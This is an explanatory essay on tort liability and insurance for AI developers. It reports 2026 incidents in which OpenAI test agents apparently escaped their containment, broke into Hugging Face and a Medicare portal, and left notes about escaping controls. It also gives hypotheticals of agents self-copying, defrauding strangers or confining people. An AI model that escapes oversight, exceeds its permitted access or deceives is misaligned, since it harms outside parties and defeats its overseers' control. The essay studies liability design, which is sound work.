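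The idea works best when the agent does something that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it. Ramakrishnan thinks that courts could treat an agent pursuing a goal as having intentions without deciding whether it is conscious. But he has several objections to relying on vicarious liability:

- Employers are liable only for acts connected with the job. If a user asks an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds somebody in an unrelated conversation, a court would have to stretch the rule to make the user or the developer pay.
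- A developer that publishes its model's files no longer controls the copies. Ramakrishnan compares it to a charity that gives a young man job training, which is not his employer when he later injures someone while working for somebody else.
- It is often unclear what would count as carelessness by a model. A court might compare a diagnostic system's error rate with that of competent doctors. Once most competent doctors use the same system, it can hardly do worse than they do. For an assistant that runs a house and burns it down, there may be no suitable comparison at all.
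- The rule could favour the wrong safeguard. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests for help with hacking, or might check users' identities before giving them access. If liability depended on how carefully the model itself behaved, the developer would have a reason to choose the training even if identity checks prevented more harm.

Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did.

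### Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

Lior argues in Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. It can be useful to make both pay.

Suppose 200 retailers use similar agents from one developer, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a €2 million loss. The expected harm is €20,000 per retailer, or €4 million in total. The developer could prevent half of it by spending €1 million to train the model to stay out of other people's accounts. Each retailer could prevent the other half by spending €5,000 to limit what its agent can delete. Both precautions save more than they cost. If only the developer is liable, it pays for the training, but the retailers have no reason to limit their agents. If only the retailers are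 liable, they limit their agents, but the developer pays for the training only if retailers understand the risk well enough to pay more for a safer agent.

Both companies can be liable for negligence because each has its own duty of care. American product liability law helps this kind of victim less because it focuses on what a product's users need and expect. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which bombing victims sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, a retailer may be satisfied with an agent that deletes quickly and rarely asks permission, even though this makes it more dangerous to everyone else.

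Contracts can then change who bears the cost. A developer's terms may cap what it owes a business customer, for instance at a year's fees, and require the customer to cover claims by outsiders. If the retailer pays €60,000 a year and has to compensate the wholesaler in full, it could recover at most €60,000 from the developer. The wholesaler never agreed to these terms, so it can still sue the developer, but the developer could then require the retailer to reimburse it. If the retailer can pay, the developer loses much of its reason to improve the model.

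Contract terms can also make an individual user responsible for whatever an agent does in their name. Someone who uses an agent to book a gym class can't inspect the model or negotiate the contract, so these terms shift the cost of harm to a person who can do little to prevent it. EU law limits this because companies can't contract out of their liability to victims under the directive.

### The remedial black hole

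Ramakrishnan uses the term "remedial black hole" for cases where almost everyone would think a victim deserved compensation but negligence law provides none. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. Even if the developer was careless in releasing the agent, the stranger may have no negligence claim because the loss is only financial. Or suppose a shop uses an agent to catch shoplifters, and the agent locks an innocent customer inside. The customer may also go uncompensated, because American courts generally allow claims for false imprisonment only when somebody intended to confine the victim.

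Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty to avoid causing financial loss would go too far. Even a general duty not to enable fraud could make a programmer liable for teaching a teenager to code if the teenager later became a fraudster. He proposes a narrower duty for AI developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them.

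He argues that a developer is closer to an agent's wrongdoing than the programmer is to the teenager's, because the developer made the agent. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against this behaviour. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let an investor's negligence claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had committed fraud. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a risk. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic. Developers have seen their models deceive people in tests, so they would struggle to argue that an agent's fraud was unforeseeable.

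Courts would have to decide which wrongs to include. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that publishes someone's private information. Existing privacy law requires at least recklessness, so holding a developer liable for mere carelessness would be a large and possibly expensive change.

The proposal also does little for victims of honest mistakes. Breaking into the wholesaler's account resembles a computer crime, so the new duty would probably apply. But the platform might instead have accidentally given the agent access to both accounts, and the agent might have mistaken the wholesaler's orders for the retailer's duplicates. The wholesaler could then lose the same €2 million and have no claim, because a human assistant who made that mistake would not have committed a crime.

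### Behavioral malfunctions

A wider duty does little for victims who can't prove that the developer breached it, so Ramakrishnan also proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. Under it, if a victim shows that a model plainly malfunctioned, the judge should let the jury consider whether the developer was careless, even without expert testimony or other evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could find for the victim but would not have to.

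The law already allows something similar. Under res ipsa loquitur, a jury can infer carelessness from the kind of accident that usually results from it. Many states also let juries infer a defect when a product obviously malfunctions. For AI, Ramakrishnan suggests that the test could be whether the model did something seriously unlawful by human standards, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety.

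He expects this to help victims who can't find an expert to testify for them. Many people at independent testing organisations used to work for the leading labs and may still own shares in them. These organisations also depend on the labs for access to models, so they have reason not to help someone sue.

A malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness for AI than for many ordinary accidents, because even a careful developer can't make an agent fully reliable. Suppose half of developers are careless, and their agents malfunction 20 times as often as those of careful developers. A malfunction then raises the probability that the agent's developer was careless from 50% to about 95%. If careless developers' agents malfunction only twice as often, the probability rises to just 67%. Juries that inferred carelessness from AI malfunctions as readily as from those ordinary accidents would in effect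 impose strict liability, which Ramakrishnan generally wants to avoid, though he is open to a narrow version for especially bad behaviour.

The jury may also not know whose carelessness to infer. The wholesaler's records might have disappeared because of the developer's training of the agent, the retailer's instructions or the platform's weak security. The malfunction doctrine would help the wholesaler only if a court first accepted that the developer owed the wholesaler a duty to prevent this type of loss.

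### Models that nobody has bought

American product liability covers harm from products that a company sells or distributes, so it does not cover harm from a model that a developer is still testing or uses only internally. Nor would it cover harm caused by someone who stole an unreleased model. Negligence law can cover all of these cases. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), for instance, Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and misuse.

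The EU directive has a similar gap for accidents during testing. But a company that uses its own system commercially in the EU may have put it into service there, so keeping a model in-house doesn't always avoid liability. China's fault standard applies whether or not the system has been sold.

Two incidents in 2026 showed that this gap matters. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that the incident involved several models OpenAI was testing internally, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

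Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. A negligence claim would not require a sale, but it might fail because of the type of loss. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it and the company has to pay for an investigation and better security. He thinks existing tort law would not compensate the company for these costs. He suggests that courts could base a new duty of care on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, because it might prohibit the conduct if courts treated the model as capable of breaking the law.

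State governments responded instead. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes the agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California opened a formal investigation that month and later served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). The state sued on November 16.

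California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public safety or other public rights. Neither claim requires OpenAI to have sold the models. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI tests models without safeguards that it includes in its public models, and that it ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI also allegedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

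The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $200,000. OpenAI has more to lose from the state's other requests, which include giving up profits from the alleged practices and changing how it operates. OpenAI replies that California is singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It says it has since strengthened safeguards across its research systems, published technical and independent reports, and notified the affected organisations. Those changes came before California sued, but public embarrassment and the threat of legal action arose together, so it is hard to tell which did more to prompt them.

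The other incident happened earlier but became public later. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had identified the breach by August 12 but did not email the responsible agency until September 10. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

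Damages would give OpenAI little reason to prevent a breach like this. The agency had to investigate and repair its system, but nobody appears to have suffered a large loss, and the agency might never have known whom to sue if OpenAI had not told it.

The political consequences were larger. Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the plan includes "significant penalties" for companies. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. These include considering mandatory incident reports and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

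Such an offence could remove the need to prove that a company intended its agent to break in. Existing offences of this kind, such as failing to prevent bribery, usually let a company defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to spend money on containing their test models even when a breach caused no loss that a court would compensate.

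In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, with fines of up to $20 million a day for violations (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). But developers would have to report serious incidents only if they happened outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the attack, even though its sponsors cited that attack as an example of the danger.

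## Whether liability makes developers test more or look away

California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer that tested less would have had fewer incidents to report. Testing lets a developer fix a flaw before it hurts anyone, and the results can help prove in court that the developer took care. In the Raine case, OpenAI cites mental health testing that it says GPT-4o passed. But test results also show what a developer knew. If the developer found a danger and released the model anyway, victims can prove their case more easily and a jury may award punitive damages.

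Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new agent has a flaw that would cause $10 million of expected harm. A test for the flaw costs $500,000 and a fix costs $5 million. If the developer never tests, victims recover 30% of their losses on average. If its files show that it found the flaw and did nothing, they recover 90%, and juries add punitive damages of twice the compensation.

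| Choice | Developer's expected cost | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $1.5m | $5m |
| Test, and fix the flaw if it exists | $3m | $3m |
| Test, and leave the flaw if it exists | $14m | $5.5m |

Testing and fixing is best for society, but the developer saves money by not testing. Once it has found the flaw, the prospect of punitive damages gives it a strong reason to act, because leaving the flaw would cost $27 million and fixing it only $5 million. But the same prospect discourages it from testing. If test results didn't affect the outcome in court, the developer could test, leave any flaw unfixed and expect to pay $2 million in total. Because they do, the cheapest plan that includes testing has an expected cost of $3 million.

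Ramakrishnan considers this a serious weakness of relying on tort law to govern AI. He accepts that it affects all dangerous products, and that fear of bad publicity would discourage some testing even without lawsuits. But regulators can require carmakers and chemical companies to test their products or disclose hazards, and he sees no comparable system for AI. Outsiders can't easily do the testing themselves, because the leading companies have most of the expertise and technology. Society therefore depends on those companies to investigate the least understood dangers, such as a model that evades human control or helps someone build a biological weapon.

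He doesn't measure how much liability has discouraged testing. The leading developers publish a good deal about their models' dangers, so other motives must often outweigh this incentive not to test, but nobody outside the companies can count the tests they decided not to run.

### Would strict liability help?

Under strict liability, a developer has less to fear from records that reveal carelessness. Ramakrishnan expects only a small improvement, because evidence that the developer knew about a danger would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

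Strict liability also gives developers more reason to avoid creating evidence that their models caused harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's files. If someone uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was used. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can log what users do, and those logs could link the model to the attack.

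Suppose that misuse of a model would cause $10 million of expected harm if the developer kept the model on its own servers, and that victims could trace 80% of that harm to the model. Publishing the model would raise the expected harm to $20 million, but victims could trace only 10% of it. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $8 million if it kept the model on its servers and $2 million if it published it, so it would have a reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it would owe nothing if keeping the model on its servers counted as reasonable care, and $2 million if it published the model without good reason. Negligence gives the better incentive in this case if courts can tell which release was reasonable.

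### When failing to test is negligent

A company can be liable in negligence for dangers it didn't know about but should have, as in *Lance v. Wyeth*, so a jury can treat a developer's failure to test as the careless act. The developer can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors also failed to test. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost.

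Like Adam Raine's parents, the victim must also prove that proper testing would have prevented the injury. Weil argues that this will be difficult because AI models are opaque.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. California's Supreme Court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), where a father and his young son had drowned in a hotel pool without a lifeguard and nobody had seen how. The court made the hotel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. A developer that skips a test leaves its victims without evidence, much as the hotel did by not providing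 a lifeguard.

In the example above, testing and fixing becomes the developer's cheapest choice if victims of an untested flaw recover more than 60% of their losses. Victims are most likely to recover that much when the danger is familiar, such as agents that leak passwords. A jury would find it harder to blame a developer for not testing for a danger nobody had thought of, so Ramakrishnan's concern is most convincing for new kinds of risk.

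### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also have the opposite effect, because of what discovery and trials reveal. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, begin by asking why doctors' organisations lobbied in the 1990s to replace negligence with strict liability for malpractice. They argue that insurers pay the damages, but a finding of negligence harms the doctor's reputation. In a negligence case, the court examines whether the harm was avoidable and how the defendant compares with others in the field. A strict liability case may establish only that the defendant caused the harm, so future patients learn much less from it.

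Jacob and Shapira therefore favour negligence for some new technologies, including self-driving cars. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, news reports blamed the company's Autopilot system, and Tesla's share price fell by 3%. Seven months later, federal investigators found no defect in the system and attributed the crash to the driver, who had ignored repeated warnings. Press coverage then became much more favourable. The example shows that an inquiry into fault can correct the public's first impression, but a regulator carried out this one without a lawsuit.

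*Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* adds to this theory that a finding of fault gives outsiders more information only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is good enough, and can otherwise mislead them. Reputation also does little to protect strangers. For example, Jacob and Shapira point out that hikers are unlikely to look up which hunters are reckless.

Car recalls provide more direct evidence. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) found that private lawyers had a direct investigative role in starting recalls. Claimants who allege a design defect usually have to hire an engineer to examine the car, and the examination can reveal a danger to other drivers. The early AI suits may serve a similar purpose. A December 2025 complaint alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI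 had cut the testing short. If the case reaches discovery, the evidence could confirm or disprove this.

Many cases end before the public learns much about them. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet* on Reynolds's research sides with plaintiffs' lawyers and warns that confidential settlements and court orders restricting access to evidence can keep safety information hidden. Jacob and Shapira are most critical of compulsory private arbitration, because it leaves no court file in which a journalist could spot a pattern. They suggest that once several people, perhaps five, have sued over the same defect, courts should release basic details of the earlier cases.

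European and Chinese courts can draw conclusions against a company that withholds its records, but a developer that never ran a test has no results to hand over to any court.

### Incident reports that nobody writes

The best evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write down comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others involved in responding to cyberattacks. It reports that lawyers often take charge after an attack. US law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared for a lawsuit (work-product immunity), so a company whose lawyer hires the investigators can argue that their findings are protected.

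Courts don't always accept this argument. After a court rejected it in a 2020 case over a data breach at the bank Capital One, many lawyers began to avoid written reports. None of the 23 lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

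Lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, the list could become evidence against it after the next attack.

Investigators said that the lack of written reports made it harder for companies to learn from attacks. Security staff had no written plan to follow or to show managers when asking for money, and lawyers sometimes made mistakes when they passed on technical advice. Companies had the most to learn from the worst failures, but these were among the least likely to produce a report. Insurers also found it harder to discover which precautions worked.

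Interviews can't show how common these practices are across the industry or whether they led to more successful attacks. Some of the secrecy may be unnecessary, since most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that specialist law firms may exaggerate the legal risk to protect their own business.

The threat of lawsuits seems to have discouraged testing much less. Privilege rarely covers security tests carried out before an attack, but most interviewees thought the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers did tone down alarming findings, and one told investigators to leave a damning assessment in draft.

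This is encouraging for AI, with one reservation. A lawyer in the study thought a security assessment was very unlikely to find the particular weakness that later caused an attack, whereas an AI developer that tests whether its agent breaks into other people's accounts is examining behaviour that could itself lead to a lawsuit. The larger danger may still come after an incident, when engineers need a frank explanation of what went wrong and the company's lawyers would prefer not to have one in writing.

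Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting a company's investigation of a cyberattack whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring the company to disclose specified facts about the attack. They would not protect tests done before the attack, because victims and regulators need those to judge whether the company was careful. A similar division could work for AI incidents.

### Protection for later improvements

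The federal rule that later improvements can't be used to prove an earlier defect also bars using them to prove negligence. But a claimant can use an improvement for other purposes, such as proving that a safeguard was feasible if the developer denies it. Many federal courts also don't apply the rule to the investigation that led to the improvement. A developer may therefore be able to keep the new safeguard out of the trial but not the report explaining why it was necessary, which gives the developer a reason to fix the problem without writing much down.

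### Published safety frameworks

Two state laws make it harder for developers to avoid creating records. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish frameworks describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack or committing theft without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act requires written safety protocols against similar dangers. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents to state officials.

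SB 53's direct penalties are small for companies of this size. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law limits them to $1 million and, unlike an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, does not focus on liability for harm. The frameworks could matter more in negligence cases, where they can become evidence of what reasonable care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that even voluntary standards, including the AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, can influence these cases.

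Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside test of each model's hacking abilities before release, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. A victim of the model's hacking could show the jury the broken promise without having to explain what good testing looks like. Someone harmed by another developer's model could cite the same framework to argue that such a test was feasible and that a careful company would have run it.

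Developers can respond by promising only "appropriate" testing, a promise that is hard to break, though a vague framework may look poor in court beside a competitor's specific one. Incident reports could lead claimants to earlier failures of the same kind, so developers also have a reason to interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly, or not to look closely at minor incidents.

*Catastrophic Liability* gives a more optimistic view of documentation. It cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that nuclear operators can significantly reduce their liability by documenting good safety management. Nuclear operators face much closer inspection than AI developers, so it would be harder for them to benefit from records that leave out the worst findings. Even so, the paper describes how Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic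 overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance procedures.

### Extra damages for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make ignorance more expensive. A developer that lost a tort case would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. The same would apply if it had not employed competent, independent evaluators to investigate that type of risk periodically. Directors and officers could be personally liable after certain catastrophes if the company had used no such evaluators.

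He also considers penalizing a developer that causes a catastrophe after leaving out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm. This would make it riskier to ignore a competitor's better test.

In the earlier example, victims of a flaw the developer didn't test for recover 30% of their losses. Extra damages that more than doubled each award would make it cheapest for the developer to test for the flaw and fix it. But the developer would owe the extra damages only after losing a case, so they would add no incentive when victims couldn't trace the harm. A developer might also look for evaluators who were unlikely to find much, and courts would have to decide whether those evaluators were competent and independent.

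Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes would be enough. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks and must give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

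## Harms too large to pay for, and the role of insurance

An AI developer with $5 billion in assets can lose at most $5 billion. If its model does $200 billion of harm, the victims go without the other $195 billion, and the developer has no financial reason to count that part when it decides how much to spend on safety. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof.

In 1986, Steven Shavell analysed how liability affects judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation* (Mason and Swanson, 1996) summarises his conclusion that such companies engage in too much risky activity, take too little care and have too little reason to buy liability insurance, because the premiums would mainly pay for protecting their victims.

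### A $200 billion harm

Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model with a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, which cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. Its expected damages are the chance of harm that remains under the regime it chooses, multiplied by $5 billion, the most it can pay.

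| Safety regime | Chance of harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if $50m is reasonable care | Under negligence, if only $200m is reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $0.4bn | $205m | $200m | $200m |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the $10 million regime, although the $200 million one would save society another $1.6 billion.

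Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better, and that it gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the two more expensive regimes. His figures support this only for the $50 million regime. If courts accept that regime as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes no damages, so it pays $50 million instead of $60 million. But if courts demand the best regime, which costs $200 million, the developer does better by being careless and risking bankruptcy.

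The developer also has to trust the court to find the $50 million regime adequate. If it sees more than a 40% chance that a jury will not, the $10 million regime is cheaper again. With more money to lose, the developer would adopt the $200 million regime. It would need at least $30 billion under negligence and at least $37.5 billion under strict liability, so negligence has a modest advantage here.

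Ramakrishnan also argues that the liability rule affects who makes decisions inside a company. Under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell the managers that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't say that, so people who think less about legal risk will make more of the decisions.

The economists Beard and Posey later pointed out that a company close to bankruptcy may even take too much care, because the money it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims. This effect is small for rare disasters. In the example, the $200 million has only a 0.1% chance of going to victims, so the effect is worth about $200,000.

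How many AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses a claim of $20 billion as a test, because he estimates that no company can buy more liability cover than that. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily pay it. Start-ups could pay less than their valuations suggest, because much of their value lies in algorithms, reputation and staff, and creditors can't seize employees who leave. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which the richest companies might be able to pay, and $16 trillion for the cost of the COVID pandemic to the United States, which nobody could.

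### Do companies take advantage of limited liability?

A company's shareholders normally lose only what they invested, and the same rule protects a parent company when its subsidiary goes bankrupt. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether this protection makes subsidiaries pollute more. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to make parents pay for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic sites. The ruling changed the law only in parts of the country where courts had not already protected parents. Akey and Appel could therefore compare plants there with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

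Over the next five years, plants in the areas where the law changed released 5–9% more toxic waste onto land than plants elsewhere, and made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra waste came from taking less care. It was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already short of money. This is some of the best evidence that companies cut precautions when they expect somebody else to pay. But it concerns cleanup costs, which averaged $43 million for the worst sites. Managers could give less weight to a disaster that may never happen, or ignore it altogether.

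Companies can also move dangerous work to firms with few assets. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how Allied Chemical hired a small company run by two of its former employees to make the pesticide Kepone in 1973. The plant contaminated its surroundings, and regulators fined the small company $3.8 million. The company, which was worth $32 at the time, never paid the fine.

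Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied the entry of small firms across the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked stricter liability in the early 1970s to more small corporations in industries where work could cause disease years later. For pollution, another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes after states adopted strict liability, but that their number did not necessarily grow.

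An AI company could do something similar by letting a start-up sell the riskiest agent built on its model. Courts can discourage this by letting victims sue the larger company, as Judge Conway did with Google. Delay also makes liability easier to avoid. Mason and Swanson show that owners facing a large, distant liability may do best to take out the profits and close the firm before anyone can sue. This could be a problem when a small company publishes a model's files and the model causes harm years later.

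### Punitive damages for near misses

In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil argues that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further reason to care how much worse it gets. He therefore proposes that courts charge developers for a catastrophe before it happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control, copies itself onto other computers and does $5 million of damage before engineers stop it. The court concludes that for every hundred incidents like this there will be one catastrophe costing $200 billion, of which the developer could pay only $5 billion. That would leave $195 billion unpaid, so the court adds a hundredth of that, $1.95 billion, to the $5 million award. Because the developer can pay this award, it has a strong reason to prevent such escapes.

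The legal obstacles are serious. US courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. This award would also be 390 times the compensation. Weil accepts that legislation is the more likely route. Nobody could defend the one-in-a-hundred figure with data, and any error in it would change the award proportionally.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small incidents and leave the large risk alone. Weil replies that the award should depend on whether the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. A developer would then gain less by merely suppressing the warning signs. But some dangers may come without warning, and Weil concedes that his proposal does little if developers don't expect near misses. The proposal would also give developers more reason to hide the near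 misses they have.

### Compulsory insurance

A government can instead require developers to insure themselves, so that more money is available and somebody else has a reason to check their work. Insurers have several ways to do this:

- Pricing. A careful company pays a lower premium.
- Conditions. The insurer covers an agent only if, for example, a person must approve its payments, and may refuse a claim if the company dropped that safeguard.
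- Audits. The insurer sends its own experts to inspect the company, before it sells the policy and afterwards.
- Deductibles. The company pays the first part of any loss itself, so it still has something to lose.

Insurers have done such work before. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the body that writes much of America's fire code, and that car insurers pay for influential crash tests. But insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the loss.

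Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer is strictly liable and has to buy $20 billion of cover, the most that Trout thinks anyone could buy. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $200 million with the $10 million regime, $100 million with the $50 million regime and $20 million with the $200 million regime. The total costs, including the regime itself and the expected loss on the developer's own $5 billion at risk, are $260 million, $175 million and $225 million. The developer now chooses the $50 million regime, but even this much insurance doesn't lead it to choose the best one, the $200 million regime. If the insurer can't tell the regimes apart and charges $200 million whatever the developer does, the $10 million regime is again the cheapest.

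The best evidence for compulsory insurance comes from Texas oil and gas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 rule that made drillers buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often after the rule, while the rate for large drillers barely changed. This is what we would expect if small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage. Many small firms cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

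Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that nobody can successfully sue has no liability for an insurer to price. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) on a Californian policy report point out that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full risk of an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost into layers. Each reactor operator must buy a set amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator pays into a shared pool, up to a fixed sum per reactor. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

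If ten AI developers each had to buy $1 billion of cover and pay up to $4 billion into the pool, an accident at one of them would release $41 billion. If the harm came to $200 billion, taxpayers or victims would bear the other $159 billion. The scheme would help the victims of a start-up, who would otherwise receive very little. But the cap would weaken the incentive for a company like Alphabet to prevent harm, because it could have paid far more than its $4 billion share and would no longer risk losing the difference.

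Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, wants governments to require liability insurance, as they do for nuclear power. CSIS is sympathetic but doubts that the rest of the nuclear scheme can be copied. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, and a reactor accident causes one local disaster. A flaw in a widely used AI model could cause thousands of separate losses across the economy on the same day, and officials would have to decide which of them belonged to one accident. CSIS therefore proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers, and introduce it in stages. Trout has suggested that a government acting as insurer of last resort should charge developers according to their risk, so that the backstop doesn't become a subsidy.

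### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if one of the leading AI companies caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would pay the rest, in shares that depended on how risky each company was. A formula would estimate each company's risk from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

This would change the incentives of the other companies more than those of the company taking the risk. Ramakrishnan's developer would still have only $5 billion to lose, so on its own it would still choose the $10 million regime. But its rivals would now be exposed to the other $195 billion. If they could pay all of it, cutting the developer's risk from 1% to 0.1% would save them about $1.76 billion in expected costs, so they would gain even if they paid the extra $190 million for the best regime themselves. Friedman expects them to respond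 by sharing safety tools, agreeing on common practices and outside audits, and forming mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Many large American law firms already insure themselves this way while competing for clients.

The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that the rivals would pay only after the company at fault had exhausted its own money, so it would be no better off than under current law. He sees a case for exceptions if the bankrupt company was close to an important safety discovery, or if a less careful competitor might buy its assets, and suggests that the rivals could then lend the money.

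The formula seems to be a bigger weakness, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size much better than its carelessness. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Rivals would also need to see one another's trade secrets to know which of them was reckless, and each would prefer to leave the checking to the others. Friedman himself points out that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find the first company liable.

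### What insurers have done with AI

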